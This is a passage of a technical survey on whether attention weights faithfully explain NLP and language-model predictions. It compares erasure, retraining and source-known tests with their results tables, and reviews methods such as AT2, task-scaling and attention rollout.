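| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.224 |
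| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.487 |

Measured by comprehensiveness, gradients beat attention on all five datasets, but measured by sufficiency, attention beat gradients on four of the five. The comparison with random tokens also depends on the metric. On e-SNLI, attention was slightly better than random by comprehensiveness and clearly worse by sufficiency.

LIME did better than attention on both metrics on every dataset, but this result warrants some caution because LIME scores words by removing them, which gives it an advantage in an erasure test.

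### Masking words and retraining the model

Both metrics test the model on text with parts removed. The prediction may change because the model lost important information or because it had never seen such input. DeYoung and colleagues reused the trained model, so they could not separate these causes.

A method from computer vision called ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids the problem by training a new model on the damaged inputs. If the removed parts were important, the new model should do worse than one trained with random parts removed. However, redundant evidence can make a good explanation score badly. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that calls a film "great" and adds that the writer "really liked it". When "great" is removed, a retrained model can still learn the label from "liked".

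Their solution, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the explanation after every round:

1. Train a model and rank the tokens of every text by importance.
2. Replace the top 10% with a mask token.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and rank the remaining tokens again.
4. Repeat until every token is masked, and compare the models at each stage with models trained on randomly masked texts.

They summarise the results as the area between the two performance curves, divided by the largest possible area, which they calculate by assuming that performance is at its fully masked level even before any masking. For example, suppose performance under random masking is 90, 80 and 50 with 0%, 50% and 100% of the tokens masked, and 90, 60 and 50 when masking follows the explanation. The area between the curves is 10, the largest possible area is 25, and the score is 40%. A negative score means that the explanation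 did worse than random masking.

The table gives these scores in percent. Integrated gradients, which takes more computation, averages the gradients at many points between a blank input and the real one.

| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 26.1 |
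| IMDb | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| bAbI 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 42.0 |
| bAbI 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

Here attention had the best average on five of the eight datasets, although its lead was often within the margin of error. It was among the best methods on every dataset except SST. The results also depended heavily on the model. On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random choice for the LSTM but were the best method for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no single method can be recommended in general, and that researchers have to measure faithfulness for each model and task. They did not test RoBERTa's own attention, because there is no agreed way to combine its many heads into one score per token.

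Retraining gives almost the opposite verdict on the tasks from Jain and Wallace's rank correlations. Attention's tau with gradients was 0.17 on bAbI 2 and about 0.4 on SST, but its retraining scores are 75.4% on bAbI 2 and 15.7% on SST. Part of the reason is that tau counts every pair of tokens, while the largest drops in performance tended to come from masking the first 10% or 20% of tokens. The retraining score also favours tasks with concentrated evidence. If one word in a story holds the answer, masking by a good ranking can remove it in the first round, but no ranking can remove all the opinions from a review full of them that quickly. Comparing methods on one dataset is therefore safer than comparing datasets. Even then, attention has an advantage on SNLI and bAbI if the second text reaches the classifier only through the attention weights.

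Retraining has a drawback for anyone who wants to explain a particular model, since each round tests a new one. Madsen and colleagues say that the test evaluates an architecture, not a trained instance of it. The test also measures whether the masked tokens were useful for predicting the correct label, so, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simpler model, it can give high scores to highlights that have no connection to the model being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels in tests of faithfulness because, like Moradi and colleagues, they think explanations should also work for wrong predictions.

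Masking can also leak the label. If a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, the retrained model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Attention weights don't depend on the label being explained, so the leak probably harms attention less than methods that score words by their support for a particular label.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a way to avoid repeated retraining. Fine-tuning includes masked texts, so the finished model has been trained on such inputs, and a separate check confirms that each masked input still resembles the training data. Researchers can then run the recursive test on a single input. The result is closer to what the reader of a heatmap needs, but the method only works for models fine-tuned this way.

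### What an average can hide

Suppose someone compares heatmaps for ten inputs with rankings known to be correct. Tau is 0.8 on five inputs and −0.2 on the other five. The mean is 0.3, the same as if tau were 0.3 on all ten.

A heatmap that orders 65% of token pairs correctly on average may be reliable on some inputs or on none, and the mean alone doesn't show which. It might order 90% of pairs correctly on half of the inputs and only 40%, which is worse than chance, on the other half. A user should then find out how the two halves differ and trust the heatmap only on the first. If the heatmap instead orders 65% of pairs correctly on every input, there is no reliable group to find.

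The diabetes predictions in Jain and Wallace's experiments resemble the first situation, because only the positive predictions were sensitive to shuffled attention weights. An average over both classes would not have described either class accurately. The user can tell these groups apart by the predicted class. If the good and bad inputs look alike, knowing that both exist is much less useful, and the user needs a test that works on each input.

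### Choosing a method for each input

In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) used such a test to choose between explanations. They used six attribution methods, including attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, and LIME. For each input, every method highlighted the same number of tokens, usually 20% of the text. They masked each set of tokens separately and kept the set that changed the model's output most.

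The table compares this approach with the best single method for each dataset, using BERT and two related models. The scores are adjusted so that higher is better for sufficiency too.

| Dataset | Comp., best single method | Comp., chosen per input | Suff., best single method | Suff., chosen per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| AG News | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
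| MultiRC | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Comprehensiveness rose on every dataset, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers chose the highlight with the largest effect when masked, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same effect. Choosing among random highlights this way would also raise it. If each of two random highlights is equally likely to lower the probability by 0.1 or 0.5, the average drop is 0.3, but always keeping the highlight with the larger drop raises the average to 0.4. A fair control would choose among six random rankings in the same way.

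Sufficiency is a better check because it was not used to choose the highlights. By this measure, choosing highlights per input beat the best single method only on AG News. But nobody knows the best single method in advance, and the highlights chosen per input were significantly more sufficient than those of individual methods in 18 of 24 comparisons. Choosing per input may therefore be a reasonable way to avoid a bad method, though the evidence that it finds the most faithful one is weak.

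The number of highlighted tokens can matter as much as the method. Chrysostomou and Aletras give the example "It's just incredibly dull". A limit of 20% leaves room for only one word, and the highlight based on attention was "incredibly". When they raised the limit to 40% and let the method and length vary, the highlight became "incredibly dull". The absence of "dull" from the first highlight may therefore reflect the limit rather than a failure of attention.

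### When the methods disagree with one another

Agreement with another attribution method is a weak test if no method is known to be right. Neely and colleagues rejected this test because recent methods often disagree with one another, especially on DistilBERT. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which both compare the input with a blank one, had a tau of 0.87 on film-review sentences with a BiLSTM, but only 0.05 on the same dataset with DistilBERT. Even two methods that both approximate Shapley values from game theory had an average tau of only 0.28.

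The verdict on attention depends on which method is used as the standard. For DistilBERT on the Quora question pairs, attention had a tau of 0.06 with integrated gradients and 0.23 with DeepLIFT. This dependence also weakens the case for models whose attention correlates better with gradients after a change in training, unless other tests support it.

Agreement was also lower on pair-sequence tasks. In the BiLSTM, mean agreement over all methods, including attention, was 0.23 on those tasks and 0.42 on single-sequence tasks. This BiLSTM passed both texts to the classifier, so missing text does not explain the difference. With that design, equal attention weights lowered SNLI accuracy only from 80.7% to 80.4%.

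Such disagreement can be interpreted in two ways. Neely and colleagues think several rankings may be equally faithful, especially on complex tasks. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which includes tests on data about criminal reoffending and credit, suggests that complex models make the true explanation harder to find, so methods go wrong in different ways. The correlation between rankings can't distinguish several good ones from several bad ones.

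### Controlling how much text the model keeps

Recent work applies similar tests to language models that generate text. Some use a softer form of erasure, in which a token's score determines how likely it is to stay in the input, so the results depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. In the sufficiency test, a token with a score of 0.8 stays with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise its vector becomes zero. In the comprehensiveness test, the same token's vector becomes zero with a probability of 0.8.

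Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this procedure. A method can do better by giving high scores to everything, because it then keeps more of the text. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17, and random scores had much better sufficiency (0.132 against 0.052).

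To correct this, they raise all the scores sᵢ of a text with m tokens to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

For instance, raising the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 to the power α = ½ gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. This keeps their order but increases their average from 0.25 to 0.4. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for all three models they tested.

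The table shows the average rank of last-layer attention over five datasets. The test on the largest model covered only eight of the nine methods.

| Model | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6th of 9 | 7th of 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4th of 9 | 4th of 9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1st of 8 | 2nd of 8 |

The ranks make some small differences look large. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top seven methods had sufficiency scores between 0.487 and 0.505. Only one of these models is large, which is not enough evidence to conclude that attention becomes more faithful as models grow.

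Attention's seventh place on Llama-3.1-8B, just below random scores, results largely from averaging across datasets. Comprehensiveness ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but never exceeded 0.82 on the other four datasets. The metric divides the change in output by the change that a blank input causes, and on BoolQ partly erased texts often changed the output more than blank ones did. The plain average therefore gives BoolQ far more influence than any other dataset. Without BoolQ, attention moves up to second place and random scores fall to eighth.

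The verdict depends on the form of erasure too. Huang and Chan also removed tokens outright, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how often the predicted label changed. By this measure, attention was the best method for Mistral-7B on the three classification datasets. By soft comprehensiveness, averaged over the same datasets, it ranked eighth of nine, below random scores. Both tests are meant to reward a method for finding tokens whose removal matters, but the label test uses only the ranking of the tokens and changes in the label. Soft comprehensiveness also uses the sizes of the scores, and it measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

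Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients, had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. The comparison favours their method because they chose how many layers it used for each dataset and model using the same kind of scores, whereas the attention baseline always used the last layer.

### Tests in which the source is known

Another approach is to construct inputs for which researchers know what the model must have used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models passages that contradict what the models had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. A model that answers "Newport" has relied on its memory. If it answers "Ankara", it has relied on the passage, and a good heatmap should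 highlight the passage, particularly the word "Ankara".

The study covered five models with up to seven billion parameters and four datasets. Its measure of how well a heatmap finds the answer was the reciprocal of the answer's rank (1 for first place, ½ for second, and so on), averaged over many inputs. Attention did worst, averaging 0.147 with one passage and 0.162 with two contradictory ones. Integrated gradients reached 0.436 with two passages. Like a mean tau, this average can hide differences between inputs. A value of 0.147 could mean that the answer always ranks about seventh, or that it ranks first in a tenth of cases and nineteenth in the rest.

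The same study also measured comprehensiveness for two models on two of the datasets, with less clear results. With one contradictory passage, attention had the best comprehensiveness of the four methods for Qwen2.5-7B on both datasets, and the worst for Pythia-6.9B on both. For Qwen2.5-7B on questions about capital cities, attention had the best comprehensiveness but the worst sufficiency.

An attention heatmap can miss the answer word and still highlight tokens whose removal changes the output. One possible reason is that, by the last layer, the hidden state of a nearby word or a full stop may hold information about the answer. Sun and colleagues examined 200 cases in which a model copied its answer from the passage but the heatmap missed it. In short passages, the highlights often fell on punctuation and common words such as "the", and in long ones on names and descriptions near the answer.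 Removing such tokens may also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the answer.

Attention weights gave both the best and the worst results in this test, depending on the choice of head. The attention baseline, which did worst, used the most influential head in the last layer. MechLight, the best method overall, also displays the attention weights of a single head, but it searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over the competing one. It scored 0.526 with two contradictory passages. However, MechLight had an advantage because it uses the competing answer, which a user would often not have.

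With two long passages, both attention-based methods tended to favour the first passage, even when the model had taken its answer from the second. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out tended to favour the second. Sun and colleagues revealed these preferences by reporting the results separately for answers from each passage. If half the answers came from each passage, a heatmap that always highlighted the first would be right half the time, and the average would not show that the heatmap was the same whichever passage the model used.

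## Can better single-input explanations be built from attention?

The success of MechLight, which displays a single well-chosen head, suggests that attention contains useful information that a plain heatmap presents badly. Some researchers have changed how models are trained so that the attention weights are easier to interpret. Others leave the model alone and combine its attention weights with other information, such as the length of the vectors or what they learned from thousands of other inputs.

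### Making the hidden states differ

Mohankumar and colleagues thought attention failed in LSTMs because the hidden states were too similar, and they tried two ways of separating them. Their diversity LSTM adds a penalty on conicity, the measure of how closely the hidden states point in the same direction:

loss = −p(y | x) + λ conicity(H)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the correct label, H is the set of hidden states, and λ was 0.5 for most datasets. Their orthogonal LSTM instead removes from each new hidden state ĥ whatever points the same way as the sum h̄ of the earlier ones:

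h = ĥ − [(ĥ · h̄) / (h̄ · h̄)] h̄

If the earlier states sum to (2, 0) and the new one is (3, 1), the model keeps only (0, 1).

The diversity LSTM was usually about as accurate as an ordinary one, but on CNN questions accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.2%, and the orthogonal LSTM reached 54.3%. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. The correlation between attention and gradients rose on every dataset except SNLI, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.51. It rose most on tasks with two texts, such as the Quora question pairs (from 0.19 to 0.58) and bAbI 2 (from 0.16 to 0.70).

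However, conicity doesn't depend on which hidden state belongs to which word. If the states for "dull" and "film" swapped places, conicity would stay the same and the heatmap would point to the wrong word. The drop in attention to punctuation suggests that such mismatches were uncommon, but the loss doesn't prevent them.

### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder addressed this problem directly in *Staying True to Your Word*. A classifier has no reason to keep a word's identity in its hidden state, so they added a penalty on the distance between each hidden state hₜ and the vector eₜ of the word at that position:

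penalty = (δ / T) Σₜ |hₜ − eₜ|²

T is the number of words, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. In another version, the model also had to predict masked words, as BERT does in pre-training. A simpler baseline appended each word's vector to its hidden state.

The table shows how many points of F1 each model lost when they shuffled its attention weights. All the models used additive attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Word vector appended | Tied to words | Masked-word task |
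|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDb | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

With their weights left alone, the tied models and those with the masked-word task scored at most 2.7 points below the ordinary LSTM.

Appending the word vector to each hidden state made little difference on four of the five datasets. The hidden state then includes the word's identity, but the rest of it can still summarise the whole text, and the classifier can keep using that summary. The attention weights will matter only if training discourages hidden states from carrying information about other words.

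Tutek and Šnajder also calculated what the classifier would predict if all the attention were on a single word. In the ordinary model, nearly every word in their example gave about the same probability as the full sentence. In the tied model, neutral words gave probabilities close to 0.5, so moving attention onto them changed the prediction.

The benefit of tying may shrink in deeper networks. With three LSTM layers, shuffling on IMDb lowered the ordinary model's score by only 1.4 points and the tied model's by 21.3. These were preliminary runs, and the masked-word version behaved erratically. As with the translation models of Moradi and colleagues, sensitivity to shuffling doesn't show that the weights highlight the right words. Tutek and Šnajder warn that their method is not foolproof, and that a single bad explanation could do harm when people base decisions on it.

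### Learning a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder as it was and added a learned number k(w) for every word w in the vocabulary. This number is the same in every text. The classifier then receives

c = Σᵢ αᵢ k(wᵢ) hᵢ

In the simplest version of this method, called task-scaling, k(w) is a learned weight multiplied by the sum of the entries in the word's vector. The model learns these weights from the whole training set, so each explanation draws on what a word usually contributes to the task.

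They tested three versions on five classification datasets with five encoders, including an LSTM and BERT, and two kinds of attention. They removed the words themselves, whereas Serrano and Smith erased attention weights. The table shows averages for the simplest version. "Product" is the attention weight multiplied by its gradient.

| Attention | Ranking | Top word flips decision, before | After | Share of words removed before a flip, before | After |
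|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Weight alone | 8.4% | 7.3% | 44% | 39% |
| Additive | Product | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32% | 17% |
| Dot-product | Weight alone | 5.4% | 4.3% | 60% | 52% |
| Dot-product | Product | 8.2% | 11.8% | 41% | 21% |

Task-scaling roughly halved the share of words that had to be removed, in order of the product ranking, before the decision changed. On the anaemia summaries, which average about 2,200 words, the number removed fell from about 220 to 44. Ranking by the weights alone improved much less, and it became slightly worse at finding the most important word.

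The formula for the logit explains the difference. With task-scaling, a two-class model computes

logit = Σᵢ αᵢ k(wᵢ) sᵢ, where sᵢ = θ · hᵢ

The gradient with respect to αᵢ is k(wᵢ)sᵢ, which includes the new score, while the weight αᵢ does not. If "the" has an attention weight of 0.6 and a learned score of 0, it appears dark on the heatmap but contributes nothing. Someone who retrains a model this way and then plots only the usual attention heatmap therefore gets little of the benefit.

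Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the product ranking with leave-one-out, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The product ranking needed fewer removals in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they ran the other three methods on models without task-scaling, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better explanation method from that of a model that is easier to explain. They report that task-scaling usually improved the other methods too.

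### Do sparser weights help?

A heatmap with three dark words is easier to read than one with fifty shades of grey. Several researchers have therefore replaced softmax with functions that can set weights to exactly zero. One of these, sparsemax, picks the set of weights p closest to the raw scores z:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises |p − z|², where the entries of p are at least 0 and add up to 1

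For the scores 0, 2 and 1 in "a dull film", softmax gave weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Sparsemax gives 0, 1 and 0.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested sparse attention functions with LSTMs and transformers on IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups. They used gradients to measure how much each input word influenced each hidden state, then computed the entropy of these influences, scaled from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has the same influence). For LSTMs, the average entropy was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax on IMDb, and 0.93 and 0.91 on SST. A sparse heatmap may therefore point to one hidden state, but that state still depends on many words.

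Meister and colleagues also varied sparsity on IMDb and found that as attention became sparser, its rank correlation with the importance of the input words fell. Part of this decline may come from the measure, because a ranking in which most words tie at zero cannot match a full ranking. But the result does not support the idea that sparsity makes attention more faithful. They suggest that a model forced to attend to few positions may spread information differently among its hidden states, as the trained adversaries of Wiegreffe and Pinter probably did.

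### Attention sinks and the length of vectors

Transformers have a fault that is easier to correct. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. Many heads put it on the first token, a separator or a punctuation mark, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink's value vector is often very short, so the head adds almost nothing to the model's computation even though the heatmap shows a large weight.

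In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the whole weighted vector and not just its weight:

contribution of token j = |αⱼ f(xⱼ)| = αⱼ |f(xⱼ)|

Here f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its weight to a start marker, 0.15 to "dull" and 0.05 to "film", and the transformed vectors have lengths 0.1, 4 and 2. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding length gives contributions of 0.08, 0.60 and 0.10. "Dull" accounts for 77% of the total, though it received 15% of the attention.

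The correction is useful for more than sinks, since it also helped in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's erasure tests, which left sinks out. But length leaves out direction, which their own measure includes. If "great" adds (3, 0) and "awful" adds (−3, 0), both contributions have length 3, but they sum to zero.

### Following attention through the layers

Vector lengths show which hidden states a head uses, but in later layers those states already mix many words. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to trace the mixture back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix A, whose rows show where each token attends. Each layer also adds its input back to its output, and rollout represents this by giving half the weight to the token itself:

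Ā = ½A + ½I

rollout = Ā_L × … × Ā₂ × Ā₁

I is the identity matrix and L is the number of layers. Suppose "film" gives 0.8 of its attention to "dull" and 0.2 to itself in the first layer, and all of it to itself in the second. The second layer's heatmap shows no connection to "dull". In the first layer, the adjusted weights of "film" are 0.4 on "dull" and 0.6 on itself, and multiplying by the second layer leaves them unchanged. Rollout therefore correctly shows that the final state of "film" contains information from "dull".

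Attention sinks contradict rollout's assumption that an attention weight is the fraction of information that moves, and multiplying the layers makes the error worse. If the first token received 57% of attention, the average Vig and Belinkov found, in all 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2, each layer would move 28.5% of the remaining weight to the first token, leaving 0.715¹², or about 2%, for the rest of the text. Rollout also leaves out the sub-layers between the attention layers, and it gives the same result for every possible output.

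### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, combined attention with a method from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible group of the others:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

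The sum runs over all groups S that exclude player i, N is the number of players, and v(S) is what the group earns. When the players are words, v is usually the model's output with only those words present. Suppose the output is 0 with neither word, 0.1 with only "not", 0.2 with only "good" and 0.8 with both. "Not" adds 0.1 on its own and 0.6 when "good" is already present, so it gets the average, 0.35. "Good" gets 0.45 by the same calculation.

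Running the model on every group of words takes far too long for most texts. Eggen and colleagues instead calculated v from a single matrix:

M = average over all heads of A × max(0, G)

Each entry of A is an attention weight, and the matching entry of G is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The method sets negative gradients to zero, so it shows only evidence for the prediction. One version of v adds up the entries of M that connect the classification token, which BERT uses to make its prediction, to the words in the group. Two other versions use the connections among the words themselves.

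They tested these methods on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news articles, measuring comprehensiveness, sufficiency and whether the model kept its prediction when given only the top fifth of the words. Methods that ran the model on many groups of words did best, and methods that used attention without gradients did clearly worse than the rest. The version based on the classification token needed one forward and one backward pass and performed about as well as SHAP, a common approximation of Shapley values.

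However, game theory contributed nothing to that result. When v is a simple sum, each word adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is its own entry in the sum. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation only returns the original entries, up to scale. The method succeeded because it multiplies attention by gradients, the same combination that did best for Chrysostomou and Aletras.

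A Shapley value is only as relevant as the payoff it divides. Eggen and colleagues mention a proof that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values, but that attention flow produces them. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers. The proof shows that it divides a total fairly, but that total is an amount of flow, not the model's output.

### Adding concepts

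Eggen and colleagues also used attention to explain how a model responds to a concept, such as stripes, across a whole class of inputs. Researchers first train a simple classifier to separate hidden states of examples with the concept from those without it, which gives a direction v in the space of hidden states. The score of token i is then

scoreᵢ = āᵢ (gᵢ · v)

Here āᵢ is the average attention from the classification token to token i, and gᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to that token's hidden state. They average the scores within each input and report the share of inputs with a positive average.

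They added attention because information about a concept spread to nearly all tokens in later layers, while attention became more concentrated. Their tests used a vision transformer, whose tokens are image patches, so the results don't show how well this works for text. They checked whether the share differed from 0.5. This test can show that a concept matters to the class, but not that weighting by attention improved the explanation.

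### Learning how much each head should count

Averaging over heads gives a head that copies the answer the same influence as one that always attends to the first token. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn a coefficient for each head instead. Their method, AT2, gives a source s, which can be a word or a sentence in the context, the score

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

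Here aₕ(s) is head h's attention to the tokens of s, averaged over the output tokens, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so it needs 1,024 coefficients.

Suppose one head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first sentence of a passage and 0.1 to the second, while another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging the heads ranks the second sentence higher, at 0.50 to 0.45. But if removing sentences from many other passages has shown that only the first head's attention tracks their influence, the first head might get a coefficient of 1 and the second head 0. The first sentence then ranks higher, at 0.8 to 0.1.

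The training works as follows:

1. Let the model respond to a prompt, and keep the response fixed.
2. Remove each token of the context with a probability of ½, by preventing the model from attending to it, and record how probable the response still is.
3. Repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 prompts, or 64,000 runs in total.
4. Choose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as strongly as possible with the logit of the recorded probability.

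After that, explaining a new response requires no removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on how a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used its own written reasoning. They measured how much the log-probability of the response fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals.

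AT2 consistently beat gradients and average attention on both measures. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each response, which takes at least 32 additional runs per response. Average attention did especially poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model answered a question about the lengths of a player's field goals in an American football game. AT2 highlighted tokens related to the answer, whereas average attention scored an apparently arbitrary token highest.

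Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2's scores to improve the model's answers on HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages from a set made up mostly of distractors. They kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and asked the model again. The answers improved more than when they chose the passages by average attention or by 32 removals per question.

The training and the tests both define influence as the effect of removing text, an advantage that gradients don't have. This definition also affects how the scores treat repeated evidence. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer, which has a probability of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0. With random removals, the answer's average probability is 0.9 when the first sentence is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so a linear model gives each sentence 0.4.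 This explanation is more useful, although it wrongly predicts that removing a single sentence would lower the probability.

### Do learned weights carry over to new tasks?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 twice for each test, once on examples from the task itself and once on a general dataset. For responses based on a supplied text, the general dataset was a collection of varied instructions. For written reasoning, it was a set of exam problems in law, logic and mathematics. Both versions performed about equally well. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were whole sentences.

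This is good evidence that some heads are reliable guides to influence across many tasks within one model. The coefficients don't carry over to other models, which have different heads. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients were in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread across all layers. AT2 also gives each head the same coefficient for every input, so a head that is informative only on certain kinds of text gets a compromise value.

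Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also learn from many examples, but their method ranks the parts of the model instead of the words in the input. It gives each attention head and each of the sub-layers between the attention layers a score Sⱼ. At every training step it draws a random budget k, which is the number of parts that may keep working normally, and computes

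mⱼ = σ(Sⱼ + c), with c chosen so that Σⱼ mⱼ = k

The function σ maps each value to a number between 0 and 1. Part j then outputs a mixture of its normal value, with share mⱼ, and its value on a comparison prompt, with share 1 − mⱼ. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. With scores of 2, 0 and −1, a budget of 1 gives shares of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, and a budget of 2 gives 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. The parts stay in the same order for every budget, so one round of training produces a ranking from which researchers can choose a circuit of any size.

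When Arora and colleagues applied the method to connections between parts, it scored 5.6 on the leaderboard of a benchmark for finding circuits, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is based on the difference between two logits, which has no upper limit, so a circuit can score higher by exaggerating the model's preference. Arora and colleagues therefore measured how often small circuits still gave the right answer the higher logit. On this measure, their method beat or came close to integrated gradients, depending on which parts they ranked.

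Some of these rankings carried over to related tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rankings for subtraction, addition and a task about months all placed the same two attention heads near the top. The more closely a ranking correlated with the one learned on a new task, the better it generally worked on that task. This transfer is narrower than AT2's, because the heads used for subtraction may differ from those used to find a name.

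The rankings also point to a limit of any explanation based on attention. Arora and colleagues found that their method and the weaker gradient methods gave clearly different rankings for the sub-layers between the attention layers, but not for the attention heads. An attention heatmap leaves out those sub-layers, no matter how well it combines the heads. Arora and colleagues' method doesn't yet explain single inputs, though they suggest training a network to produce separate scores for each example.

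### Why not use a saliency method?

Bastings and Filippova question whether attention-based explanations are worth improving. They argue that most papers in the debate have the same goal, finding the input tokens that mattered most for a prediction, and the same implied user, a developer who needs a faithful answer more than a convincing one. Input saliency methods, such as gradients and leave-one-out, exist for this purpose. Given this goal and user, they consider it "impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention". They also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients instead of just using the gradients.

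The objection is convincing against plain heatmaps, but saliency methods are not a single reliable alternative, because a developer has to choose among them and their results often conflict. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which gradients measure, from saliency, which gradient times input measures. If the output is 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the inputs are 0.1 and 4, the output is more sensitive to the first input, but the second contributes 2 and the first only 0.2. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method, and they acknowledge that some have proved unreliable. In Madsen and colleagues' retraining tests, attention did better than gradients for LSTMs on all eight datasets.

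The other reply is about the compute and memory that gradients need. Bastings and Filippova anticipated it. They note that a gradient takes one line of code and at most one forward and one backward pass, which they call "still extremely efficient". That was reasonable for the small classifiers of 2020. With a long document in a large language model, a backward pass needs a lot of memory, and explaining each sentence of a ten-sentence response separately takes ten backward passes.

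Attention has its own memory problem. A full matrix for 100,000 tokens has ten billion entries per head, so efficient implementations never store it. AT2 needs only the rows for the sentence it explains, which it can recompute from the hidden states. For a 30-token sentence, that is three million entries per head. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 took less than half as long as a forward pass and about an eighth as long as a backward pass. They did not report times for much longer contexts, where the saving should matter most.

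The 64,000 training runs take a lot of compute up front. If those runs take about as long as the ones they replace, AT2 must produce roughly 2,000 explanations before it uses less total compute than a method that needs 32 removals each time, and between 14,000 and 19,000 before it uses less than gradients. A company that shows sources for every answer would pass these numbers quickly, but a developer investigating a few strange predictions would not. For that developer, Bastings and Filippova are right that a saliency method is the better choice on compute.

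AT2 is also consistent with much of their argument. It defines influence as the effect of removing text, as leave-one-out does, and uses attention only to predict that effect with little computation. The methods for recurrent models depart further from ordinary attention heatmaps, because they require training a new model and can't explain a prediction that an existing model has already made.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that attention may be useful for a different goal or user. They cite a 2019 study in which people completed a task faster with attention trained with supervision than with random or ordinary attention. Those users needed help with their own work, so the speed of their decisions was a sensible test, though it didn't measure whether the heatmaps were faithful.
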